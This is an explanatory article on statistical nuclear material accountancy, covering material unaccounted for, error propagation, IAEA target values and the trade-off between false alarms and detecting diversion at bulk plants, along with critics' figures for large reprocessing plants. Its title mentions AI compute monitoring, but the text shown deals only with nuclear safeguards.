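# False-alarm probabilities in nuclear material accountancy and their use for monitoring AI compute

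## How a plant's nuclear material is accounted for

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring the plutonium and uranium in a plant and comparing the result with the written records to find out whether any is missing. Plant operators and national authorities do it to keep control of what they hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their figures as part of its safeguards, the technical measures it uses to verify that states keep their commitments on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Most of those commitments come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Apart from the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, states that join the treaty renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

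The agreements that put this into practice follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Accountancy is the fundamental measure, and seals, cameras and similar devices complement it. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so the Agency does not have to prove what the material was for.

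The IAEA (1983), in a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards, attributed the motives for acquiring nuclear weapons to insecurity, political tension, power and prestige, much as with other advanced arms. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it might take this material from a plant it has declared to inspectors because the plant may already hold it in a convenient form. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) estimates that turning a pure plutonium compound into metal weapon components takes one to three weeks, provided the necessary workshops exist and someone has tested the process. For plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, it estimates one to three months.

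A state that wants nuclear weapons can leave the treaty at three months' notice, but other governments might take that as a declaration of intent and respond with economic, political or even military pressure. It can also build a secret fuel cycle, which breaches the treaty and requires constructing everything from scratch. Quietly diverting material from an existing plant avoids both the announcement and much of the construction. Safeguards are meant to remove that advantage. According to the 1983 booklet, the risk of detection need only be high enough that a state bent on nuclear weapons would prefer some other path. Since the possible diverter is the state itself, perhaps with the operator's help, the Agency cannot take the plant's records on trust, so its inspectors make their own measurements.

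### Items and bulk material

In most reactors and fuel stores, nuclear material comes as separate, identifiable items, typically fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods that stay intact throughout their time at the site. An inspector can count the assemblies, check their identities against the site's records, confirm that nobody has opened them, and use radiation measurements to rule out dummies. For these items, the difference between the recorded and physical stock should be exactly zero. Any other figure calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a bookkeeping error.

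An inspector who can notice one missing assembly will also notice a loss well before it is large enough for a weapon. According to the IAEA booklet, an assembly for a typical research reactor normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, while the amount of concern is 25 kg. An assembly from a common type of power reactor contains at most about half the amount of concern for plutonium.

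Bulk material is either loose (a liquid, gas or powder) or made up of so many small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody identifies them one by one. Plants that enrich uranium, convert it from one chemical form to another or make it into fuel all handle bulk material, as do reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. Their operators must weigh containers, measure the volume in tanks, and take samples and send them to a laboratory, and each step has some error. In 1983 the Agency put the resulting uncertainty at roughly 1% of the material measured, and stressed that this did not mean any material had been physically lost. In a large plant, however, 1% can be more than the amount needed for a bomb.

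### Closing the balance

An operator compares its books with its stock for a defined area over a defined period. The area, called a material balance area, is a plant or part of a plant for which the operator can measure all nuclear material that crosses the boundary and can determine, when necessary, how much is inside. Most facilities form a single area. For a fuel fabrication plant, the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) suggests three areas, covering the store of incoming material, the process and the store of finished products. The two stores hold countable items. Giving the process its own balance makes a discrepancy there easier to detect, because the balance no longer includes the large stocks in the stores. It also separates disagreements with suppliers about the weight of a delivery from losses inside the plant.

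The balance period is the time between two physical inventories. A physical inventory is a measurement, or an estimate derived from measurements, of all the material present. To take one properly in a bulk plant, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and ideally bring the contents into a form that instruments can measure accurately. The IAEA noted in 1983 that this often took longer than seven to ten days and that most operators would be reluctant to do it more than once or twice a year. The IAEA required at least one complete inventory a year.

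Between inventories the operator records receipts, shipments and other changes. Adding these to the last physical inventory gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the amount that the next physical inventory finds:

MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. Its book inventory is 20 + 1,000 − 990 = 30 kg. At the end of the year the staff measure everything on site and find 27 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 − 27 = 3 kg. Because MUF is positive, it is an apparent loss. It would be negative if the staff had found more than 30 kg.

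The first innocent cause of MUF is measurement error, which is always present at a bulk plant. The MUF of 3 kg is a small difference between large numbers, and small errors in those numbers are enough to produce it. If the plant in fact received 997 kg of plutonium and the instruments at the entrance read 0.3% too high, the missing 3 kg never existed.

Another is hold-up, the material that stays behind in pipes, filters, process vessels and the surrounding work areas after the plant shuts down. The operator is supposed to include it in the inventory, but it is hard to measure. The estimates come mostly from models of the particular equipment and are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. Some of the material comes out at the next filter change, but the IAEA glossary notes that material plated onto the walls of fixed piping may not be found until workers dismantle the plant. Hold-up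 can also raise MUF one year and lower it the next. If the missing 3 kg stayed unnoticed in the pipework and the staff flushed it out and measured it the following year, that year's MUF would be −3 kg and the sum over both years would be zero. This is one reason the Agency follows the cumulative MUF as well as each year's.

When an operator measures the plutonium in a drum of waste before discarding it, the operator records the amount as a decrease and no discrepancy results. Plutonium that leaves unmeasured, in rinse water or on contaminated gloves, stays on the books, so they show more plutonium than the plant holds. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires each state's accounting system to include procedures for evaluating "unmeasured inventory and unmeasured losses".

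Records can also contain clerical mistakes, such as a transposed digit, a container listed twice or a shipment booked in the wrong period. These can happen at any plant, including those that only count items. MUF is judged against σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce. The Agency's definitions exclude mistakes from estimates of measurement error, so a badly copied number can set off an alarm that could not be predicted from instrument accuracy.

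The IAEA handbook still treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, though not in itself as an indication of diversion. So the 3 kg seems best read as an amount that nobody has yet explained.

### How much material matters

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends partly on what someone could do with it. The Agency's unit for this is the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The current values in the IAEA glossary are these:

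| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The first three rows are direct-use materials, which can be made into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor. The last two need one of these steps, so their values are much larger. The extra step also gives inspectors more chances to detect a diversion. In 1983 the Agency reported that, at a few plants handling material such as low enriched uranium, measurement uncertainty had forced it to aim to detect losses of up to five significant quantities instead of one. It defended this by arguing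 that a diverter would still have to put the uranium through a reactor or an enrichment plant.

An SQ is best understood as a planning figure, a definite amount to design inspections around. The figures for direct-use material go back to threshold amounts in a 1967 United Nations report. They exceed the critical mass, the minimum for an explosive chain reaction, because they allow for the material a manufacturer would unavoidably lose. According to the IAEA booklet, the nuclear-weapon states could make a weapon with less by using highly sophisticated techniques. The 3 kg in the example is three-eighths of an SQ.

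### The test and its two errors

A bulk plant will almost never report a MUF of exactly zero, so the Agency uses a hypothesis test to decide when the figure is too large to attribute to measurement error. The null hypothesis is that nothing is missing and the true MUF is zero. The evaluator works out how far from zero measurement error could reasonably push the observed MUF, sets an alarm threshold there, and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed MUF is beyond it. A MUF of 3 kg would stand out at a plant where σMUF is 1 kg but not at one where it is 5 kg.

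Such a rule can make two kinds of error. In a type I error, it signals a loss when nobody has taken anything. The probability of this error, α, is the false-alarm probability. In a type II error, which has probability β, it fails to signal a loss when someone has taken material. The detection probability is therefore 1 − β.

To calculate α, one needs to know only how the measurements behave when nothing is missing, but to calculate β one must also specify how much is missing. A test that nearly always detects a loss of 20 kg may nearly always miss a loss of 1 kg, so a detection probability means little unless the amount is stated. α is the chance of an alarm at a plant where no diversion has taken place, not the chance that a given alarm is false. The Agency chooses α before it runs the test and keeps it small to limit the number of false anomalies its staff have to investigate.

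A result below the threshold does not show that all the material is there. INFCIRC/153 partly addresses this by requiring the Agency's technical conclusion to state, for each material balance area, the MUF over a specific period and "the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". In the Agency's usage, these limits are the upper and lower bounds of a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated degree of confidence. A MUF of 3 kg indicates a genuine discrepancy if the limits are 2 kg either way, but if they are 10 kg either way, it is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 13 kg, which is well over one significant quantity.

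### Honest books and false books

Someone who wants to remove plutonium from the example plant has a choice about the records. Suppose for simplicity that the measurements are perfect and the plant really should contain 30 kg at the end of the year.

The diverter can take 3 kg and let the operator report the 27 kg that remain. Every entry in the books is then true, and the loss appears as a MUF of 3 kg. The Agency calls this diversion into MUF. The diverter hopes that σMUF is large enough for the evaluator to attribute the 3 kg to measurement error, which is more likely when instruments are poor, scrap is badly measured and throughput is large.

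The diverter can instead take the 3 kg and keep declaring 30 kg. The books balance and MUF is zero, but the records are now false because some containers hold less than their labels state. An inspector cannot detect this from the operator's figures alone and has to measure the right containers accurately enough to notice the shortfall. This is called diversion into D, after the D statistic, which scales up the differences between the operator's and the inspector's values in a sample to the whole group of items or the whole area.

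An operator can also hide a theft by falsifying the waste records instead of the stock. If the operator records 3 kg of waste that never existed, total decreases rise to 993 kg, the book inventory falls to 27 kg and MUF is again zero. The same entry would properly explain an innocent loss, so it can hide the theft unless inspectors verify the waste.

A diverter can also combine the two methods, letting part of the missing material show up in MUF and hiding the rest with false declarations, so that the discrepancy in each test is smaller. The Agency therefore also calculates an inspector's estimate of MUF, which replaces the operator's figures with values based on the inspectors' own measurements where these are available. If those measurements cover most of the major groups of material, the estimate can reveal a loss by either method.

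## How measurement errors add up to the uncertainty of a balance

Whether the example plant's MUF of 3 kg justifies an alarm depends on σMUF. No instrument measures σMUF directly, so evaluators calculate it from the errors of all the scales, tanks, laboratories and radiation detectors that contributed to the balance. This calculation is called error propagation.

### Random and systematic errors

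A common model of measurement error, which Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, apply to safeguards data, is

measured value = true value × (1 + S + R)

S is the systematic error and R is the random error, both as fractions of the true amount. If the true amount of plutonium in a batch is 20 kg, and S is −0.3% and R is +0.4%, then the measured value is 20 × 1.001 = 20.02 kg. The next batch has a new R but the same S. S usually changes only when someone recalibrates the instrument.

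In the model, both errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation that indicates their typical size. S stays fixed throughout a series of measurements, but the staff do not know its value. They can measure reference materials with a certified content and correct for the offset they find, but that correction has its own error, so some unknown bias remains. The model therefore treats S as a single random draw that affects the whole series, and "a systematic error of 0.3%" means that the standard deviation of that draw is 0.3%.

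The two errors behave differently when an operator adds up many batches. Some random errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and for batches of equal size their sum grows only with the square root of the number of batches. A systematic error pushes every batch in the same direction, so it grows in proportion to the total amount. The arithmetic is easiest with variances, which are squared standard deviations. If an operator measures a total of M kilograms in n equal batches, the variance of the measured total is

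M² × (δS² + δR²/n)

where δS and δR are the standard deviations of S and R. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the equivalent rule for errors in kilograms: n² times the systematic variance plus n times the random variance. Dividing the same material into more batches shrinks the random term and leaves the systematic term as it was.

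The evaluator calculates σMUF from these totals by adding the variances of the four parts of the balance (beginning inventory, increases, decreases and ending inventory) and taking the square root. The variances add even though the balance subtracts two of the amounts, because an error in a shipment can distort MUF as much as an error in a receipt. This sum is valid only if the errors in the four parts are independent.

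### The 1,000 kg plant

Suppose the plant receives its 1,000 kg in 50 batches of 20 kg, which it measures with a random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.3%. It ships 990 kg in 99 cans of 10 kg, which it measures with a random error of 0.2% and a systematic error of 0.1%. The beginning and ending inventories have independent errors of 1.0 and 1.5 kg. All these figures are illustrative.

For the receipts, the random error of one batch is 0.5% of 20 kg, or 0.1 kg, and 50 such errors contribute a variance of 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 kg². The systematic error is 0.3% of 1,000 kg, or 3 kg, which contributes 9 kg². The same steps for the shipments complete the sum:

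| Part of the balance | Random variance (kg²) | Systematic variance (kg²) | Total (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 0.50 | 9.00 | 9.50 |
| Shipments | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Beginning inventory | – | – | 1.00 |
| Ending inventory | – | – | 2.25 |
| Whole balance | | | 13.77 |

The square root of 13.77 is about 3.7, so σMUF is 3.7 kg. The observed MUF of 3 kg is therefore unremarkable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about four in ten balances at a plant with no diversion would show a discrepancy at least that large in either direction. One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is only slightly more than twice σMUF, which limits the chance of detecting its loss.

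The systematic error of the input measurement contributes 65% of the variance. Halving it to 0.15% would reduce σMUF from 3.71 to about 2.65 kg. Dividing the same 1,000 kg into 100 batches instead of 50 would double the measuring work but reduce σMUF only to 3.68 kg. Even if the operator eliminated every random error in the receipts and shipments, σMUF would still be 3.6 kg.

Recalibrating is more useful. If the operator recalibrates the input instruments halfway through the year and the new systematic error is independent of the old one, each error affects only 500 kg. The systematic variance of the receipts then falls from 9 to 4.5 kg², and σMUF falls to about 3.0 kg. This reduction is lost if both calibrations use the same faulty reference material.

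A systematic error can also cancel between the two sides of the balance. If one instrument measured both receipts and shipments and read 0.3% too high throughout, the error in their 10 kg difference would be 0.3%, or 30 grams. Reprocessing plants can seldom use this cancellation, because plutonium arrives in dissolved fuel and leaves as a purified product, and the two need different measurements.

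The example also shows why evaluators want separate figures for random and systematic error. A laboratory might combine the 0.5% random error and the 0.3% systematic error and report a single uncertainty of 0.58% per batch. If all of that were random, the error in 1,000 kg would be 0.8 kg, and if all of it were systematic, the error would be 5.8 kg. The correct figure is 3.1 kg, which the evaluator cannot work out from the 0.58% alone. Laboratories commonly report one combined figure because they follow a general guide to measurement uncertainty that applies well beyond the nuclear industry. Measurement experts who met in 2010 had what the IAEA later described as a "passionate discussion" about this practice, and agreed to publish both components alongside the total.

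### Standards for a whole balance

The international standards of accountancy provide a benchmark for a σMUF of 3.7 kg. These standards, which date from the 1970s, are the relative uncertainties that a plant of a given type should achieve in closing a balance under normal operation. The IAEA glossary lists 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 0.8% for uranium in reprocessing and 1% for plutonium in reprocessing. It lists 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores.

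The example plant's σMUF of 3.7 kg is 0.37% of its throughput, which is better than either plutonium standard. A reprocessing plant of the same size that only just met its standard would have a σMUF of 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity (8 kg). Because the standard is a percentage of throughput, a plant with ten times the throughput that only just met it would have a σMUF of 100 kg, but the significant quantity would still be 8 kg.

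The Agency still compares each plant's σMUF with these standards, although nobody has revised them. They reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago, so meeting them is weak evidence that a plant measures as well as it now could. They also do little to identify the cause of a poor result, since a σMUF of 1.5% of throughput could come from a badly calibrated tank, careless sampling or an inventory full of scrap.

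### Target values for single measurements

Each international target value is a pair of random and systematic errors that a typical industrial laboratory or an inspector in the field should achieve when measuring one sample or item. A laboratory working under ideal conditions could do better. The values are a goal and a reference, and have no regulatory force of their own. However, safeguards agreements require operators' measurement systems to match the latest international standards in quality, and the glossary includes the target values among those standards.

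A European working group drew up the first list in 1979, for chemical analysis only. The IAEA published its first edition in 1993, adding weighing, volume measurement and radiation counting, and released new editions in 2000 and 2010. The current edition is *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

The values come mostly from past inspections. When inspectors remeasure an item that the operator has already measured, the Agency stores both results, and its database now covers more than 30 years. Within one inspection, the systematic errors of both parties stay fixed, so the scatter in the differences between their results reflects random error. If the average difference changes between inspections by more than random error would produce, the change reflects systematic error.

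Evaluators also have to estimate how much of the random error comes from the operator's measurements and how much from the inspector's. Bonner and colleagues describe a method for this by the statistician Frank Grubbs. If one drum holds more uranium than another, the operator's and the inspector's results will both tend to be higher for it, but their random errors are independent. The covariance of the two sets of results, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting it from the variance of the inspector's results gives an estimate of the inspector's random error variance. The method assumes that the operator has not falsified the figures.

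Since 2010 the Agency has made two main changes. Where it has too few paired results, the 2022 edition includes "prospective" values, which experts derive from laboratory data or an analysis of the method, until inspections provide enough data to replace them. The Agency also no longer waits ten years between revisions. According to *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024), a network of more than 100 experts now supports a continuous review, which can change a value or add a method as needed. The 2022 edition is the current base text, but individual values in it may change without a new edition.

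### Weighing, chemical analysis and radiation counting

The target errors in the 2022 edition range from 0.01% for the best large scales to 20% for some gamma-ray measurements of uranium enrichment. The table gives a selection, where mixed oxide means fuel made of uranium and plutonium oxides:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% |
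| Volume in the main measuring tank, new large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Volume in the main measuring tank, older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Taking a sample of dissolved spent fuel | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium in that sample, by isotope dilution | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium oxide, by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Can of plutonium oxide, by neutron counting | 1% | 0.5% |
| Clean mixed-oxide scrap, by neutron counting | 5% | 2% |
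| Waste drum containing plutonium, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% |
| Hold-up, by gamma-ray measurement | no value yet | no value yet |

Weighing is the most accurate step. Even load cells for containers of up to 15 tonnes have target errors of only 0.05%, though hanging them from a crane outdoors can double this. For liquids, the operator calculates the volume in a tank from the liquid's density, its temperature and the pressure at a certain depth. The result depends heavily on how carefully the staff calibrated the tank and mixed its contents.

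The operator can't tell from weight or volume how much of the material is plutonium, so they send a small sample to a laboratory for destructive analysis, which normally destroys the sample's physical form. In a titration, the analyst adds a reagent of known strength until a chemical reaction is complete, then calculates the plutonium content from the amount used. In isotope dilution, the analyst mixes in a known quantity of a plutonium isotope that is rare or absent in the sample, then measures the proportions of the isotopes with a mass spectrometer. The added isotope makes up a smaller share of the mixture when the sample contains more plutonium.

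The input measurement of a reprocessing plant combines several of these steps. For an older tank, adding the variances from the target values for volume, density, sampling and isotope dilution gives a random error of about 0.47% and a systematic error of about 0.35%. The 0.5% and 0.3% in the example are therefore realistic. A new, carefully calibrated tank reduces the systematic error only to about 0.30%, because most of the remainder comes from sampling and analysis. Part of the sampling error is systematic because some of the liquid evaporates when an airlift draws the sample from the tank.

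Radiation counting, or non-destructive assay, needs no sample and can measure material in a closed container. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and emit several neutrons at almost the same moment. A neutron coincidence counter registers neutrons that arrive close together, and the staff convert the count into grams by comparing it with counts from known standards. For uranium, a detector can measure the intensity of the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at one energy, and the staff infer the enrichment from that intensity. Inspectors rely on these methods because they are quick and portable, but their errors are usually several times those of laboratory analysis.

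Measurement errors can also be larger than calculated. Burr and colleagues report that calculations from the known sources of error in the gamma-ray method predict a random error of less than 0.5% to about 1%. Comparisons with operators' values show 2 to 4% for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide, and for some items the total error is as high as 20%. The method assumes a uniform material and a container wall much like the one used in calibration, but the contents of a drum are often uneven, few drums closely resemble the calibration standards, and conditions in a plant vary. If an evaluator used the calculated errors to work out σMUF, the result would be too small, and the plant would set off more false alarms than intended.

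### Why hold-up and waste are measured worst

Hold-up is hard to measure accurately. Staff cannot weigh the powder inside a ventilation duct without dismantling the duct, a sample scraped from one spot is a poor guide to the rest, and the deposit does not resemble a known standard. A detector outside the duct can measure radiation, but the reading depends on the thickness of the metal, the distance and how the deposit has spread, and staff have to guess or model most of these. The 2022 target values still give no figures for measuring hold-up with gamma rays. For neutron counting of plutonium in a glove box (a sealed cabinet with fitted gloves for handling the material), the targets are 10% random and 5% systematic error.

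A drum of waste may hold a few grams of plutonium scattered among gloves, plastic and metal. Hydrogen in the plastic affects the neutron count, and no small sample can represent the mixture. Dirty scrap has the same problem. The target for its sampling error alone is 10%, however good the laboratory, so counting neutrons from the whole container can be better. A neutron counter that also registers neutrons arriving in threes has a target of 5% random and 1% systematic error for dirty mixed-oxide scrap.

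A large percentage error matters little if the amount is small. Suppose the example plant also discarded 10 kg of plutonium in 200 drums, with the target errors for waste. The error in the total would be about 0.5 kg, almost all of it systematic, and σMUF would rise only from 3.71 to 3.74 kg. Hold-up can be a bigger problem because it builds up in the plant and enters the balance through the inventories. If 5 kg of the plutonium in the ending inventory were hold-up and the staff could estimate it only to within 30%, that alone would account for the 1.5 kg of error in the example. If the operator halved the systematic error of the input measurement, the two inventories would become the largest source of uncertainty. Cleaning out the equipment before taking stock would then reduce σMUF more than improving the laboratory would.

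## How the alarm threshold trades false alarms against missed diversions

With σMUF at 3.7 kg, the example plant's MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable, but a MUF of 30 kg would not be. The evaluator has to set an alarm threshold between the two. With a lower threshold, the evaluator misses fewer real losses but gets more alarms at plants where nothing is missing.

### The test of a single balance

When nothing is missing, MUF scatters around zero with a standard deviation of σMUF. Burr and colleagues explain that evaluators treat this scatter as a normal distribution because a balance combines many measurements, and the sum of many separate errors tends towards that shape. The evaluator chooses α and raises an alarm if

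MUF > z(1−α) × σMUF

Here z(1−α) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability α. For an α of 5% it is 1.645, which puts the example plant's threshold at 6.1 kg. For an α of 1% it is 2.326, and the threshold is 8.6 kg. According to Burr and colleagues, the threshold is usually between 2 and 3 standard deviations, which corresponds to an α between 2.3% and 0.13%.

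Now suppose that someone has taken L kilograms and left the books true. The measurement errors are the same as before, but MUF scatters around L instead of zero. The detection probability is the chance that L plus the error exceeds the threshold:

1 − β = Φ(L/σMUF − z(1−α))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a loss of 8 kg at the example plant, L/σMUF is 8/3.7 = 2.16. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 0.52, and Φ(0.52) is 0.70. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 70% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

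A loss equal to the threshold sets off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. A smaller loss can also set off the alarm if the error raises MUF enough, so the threshold is not the smallest loss that the test can detect.

The test above raises an alarm only for losses. An evaluator may also want an alarm for a large apparent gain, which can indicate bad records or hold-up from an earlier year. If the total α stays at 5%, each direction gets 2.5% and the multiple rises to 1.96. The chance of detecting the 8 kg loss then falls from 70% to 58%.

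### The 3.29σ rule

The formula for the detection probability can be rearranged as

z(1−α) + z(1−β) = L/σMUF

The right-hand side depends on the loss and the quality of the measurements. Once these are fixed, the evaluator can only choose how to divide the total between the two terms on the left. A smaller α increases the first term and reduces the second, which lowers the detection probability.

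For 95% detection with 5% false alarms, both terms are 1.645. The loss must therefore be

L = 3.29 × σMUF

If the test also covers gains, the sum is 1.96 + 1.645 and the factor becomes 3.61. The rule gives the loss that a plant can detect reliably, which at the example plant is 12.2 kg, or about one and a half significant quantities.

It also gives the accuracy a plant needs. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium with these probabilities, σMUF must be no more than 8/3.29, or about 2.4 kg (2.2 kg if the test also covers gains). *Design Features to Facilitate IAEA Safeguards at Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plants* (Harms, Mullen and colleagues, 1981), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used a similar limit of about 2.5 kg. If a plant's σMUF is 1% of its throughput, it can process only about 240 kg of plutonium per balance period before σMUF exceeds 2.4 kg.

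### What a stricter threshold costs

The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg at different thresholds. The last column assumes that the example plant has halved the systematic error of its input measurement, which reduces σMUF to 2.65 kg.

| Threshold | False-alarm probability | Threshold when σMUF is 3.7 kg | Detection when σMUF is 3.7 kg | Detection when σMUF is 2.65 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
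| 1.28σ | 10% | 4.7 kg | 81% | 96% |
| 1.645σ | 5% | 6.1 kg | 70% | 92% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 7.4 kg | 56% | 85% |
| 2.33σ | 1% | 8.6 kg | 43% | 76% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 11.1 kg | 20% | 51% |

For a plant with one balance a year, lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% reduces false alarms from an average of one every twenty years to one a century. It also raises the threshold above 8 kg, so the evaluator would miss a loss of 8 kg more often than not. At a threshold of 3σ, a false alarm would occur about once in 740 years, but the evaluator would miss four out of five 8 kg losses.

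Lowering the threshold catches more diversions but causes more false alarms. To detect the loss 95% of the time with a σMUF of 3.7 kg, the evaluator would have to set the threshold at 1.9 kg and accept an α of 30%. The example plant's 3 kg would then trigger an alarm even though nothing was diverted, as would the results in nearly one in three years without a diversion.

Only a smaller σMUF can reduce false alarms and missed diversions at once. Better measurements that cut σMUF to 2.65 kg let the plant lower α from 5% to 1% while raising its detection probability from 70% to 76%.

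Harms and colleagues looked for ways to achieve this at a model plant that turns 1,536 kg of plutonium a year into fuel. They calculated a σMUF of 2.96 kg, or 0.193% of throughput, with about 94% of the variance coming from systematic errors. By the formula above, such a plant would detect a loss of 8 kg about 85% of the time at an α of 5%. They proposed, among other things, using the same analytical method for the incoming powder and the finished pellets, so that part of the systematic error would cancel. They concluded that such improvements would let a plant of that size meet the detection goals even for a diversion spread over a year, but that accountancy alone would not be enough for plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year.

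### A large reprocessing plant

A reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and just meets the international standard of 1% has a σMUF of 80 kg. With one balance a year and an α of 5%, its alarm threshold is 132 kg, more than 16 significant quantities. For a loss of 8 kg, L/σMUF is 0.1, and the detection probability is Φ(0.1 − 1.645), or about 6%. The loss would have to reach 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the detection probability to reach 95%.

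A detection probability of 6% is barely above the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing, so the result is very weak evidence about whether 8 kg has gone. An alarm would multiply the odds of such a loss by about 1.2, and the absence of an alarm would reduce them by about 1%. At the example plant, by contrast, an alarm multiplies the odds by 14, and its absence cuts them to about a third of their previous value.

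Moving the threshold does not help much either. With an α of 20%, the evaluator would detect the 8 kg loss at the large plant 23% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would require an α of 94%, so almost every balance would set off an alarm even when no material was missing.

A modern plant may do considerably better than the 1% standard. If σMUF were 0.3% of throughput, or 24 kg, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would still be only 9%, although the loss that the test detects 95% of the time would fall to 79 kg. Even with the 0.193% that Harms and colleagues calculated for their much smaller fuel plant, the chance of detecting 8 kg would be only 13%, and the loss detected 95% of the time would be 51 kg.

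To bring σMUF down to 2.4 kg, the large plant would have to close its annual balance to within 0.03% of its 8,000 kg throughput. The 0.2% target for the systematic error of isotope dilution alone is 16 kg. If the laboratory recalibrated every month and each new error were independent, this contribution would fall to 4.6 kg, still almost twice the limit for the whole balance. The other way to reduce the σMUF of each test is to close smaller balances more often, but the false-alarm allowance must then be divided among the repeated tests.

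### The critics' figures

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, and Lyman (2005) returned to his argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller considered a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with an annual inventory and an uncertainty of 1%. The smallest loss detectable with 95% probability was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly below 263 kg because it is based on a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium instead of 8,000 kg.

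The 3.29σ rule came from the Agency itself, which called the result the expected accountancy capability. The Agency based its "accountancy verification goal" on this result, so that existing measurements could meet the target. Lyman reports that the term is missing from the 1991 inspection criteria and the 2001 edition of the safeguards glossary, and suggests that dropping it could be a way to conceal poor performance. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) objects to the goal itself, because the Agency had lowered its standard to fit what its methods could achieve. That is a fair objection to calling 246 kg a goal, but the figure was useful as a statement of capability because it showed how far a plant was from being able to detect a loss of 8 kg.

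The alarm threshold is 123 kg, and a loss of twice that, 246 kg, would trigger an alarm 95% of the time. Lyman also interprets the 246 kg too strictly, as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had occurred. How certain an evaluator should be after an alarm depends partly on how likely a diversion was beforehand. This correction barely weakens Miller's case, since 123 kg is still about 15 significant quantities.

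Cochran (1998), in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards*, applied the same rule to a much smaller plant, at Tokai in Japan. The plant reprocessed about 90 tonnes of fuel a year containing some 0.9% plutonium, so an uncertainty of 1% gave a σMUF of about 8 kg. Cochran concluded that nobody could detect the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium a year there. At an α of 5%, one annual balance would detect a loss of 8 kg only 26% of the time, but a loss of 24 kg, three significant quantities, 91% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on how much plutonium a bomb needs. Cochran argued that the significant quantity should be cut from the Agency's 8 kg to 1 kg, which would require a σMUF of no more than about 300 grams.

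Cochran's figure for the Russian reprocessing plant at Mayak is weaker. Cochran multiplied the typical discrepancy described by the chief engineer, 15 kg per reprocessing campaign, by 3.3 and concluded that the plant fell short of the Agency's standard by a factor of six. But the 15 kg was the MUF itself, and the 3.3 multiplier applies to σMUF. A plant that loses a similar amount to waste and pipework in every campaign can have a large MUF that varies little. The 15 kg discrepancy is a sign of poor accounting, but it does not establish the factor of six.

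*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) estimated, based on discrepancies of 0.5 to 1% of throughput, that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection. A plant separating 8,000 kg a year handles about 670 kg a month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, so the estimate is reasonable if accountancy is the only safeguard.

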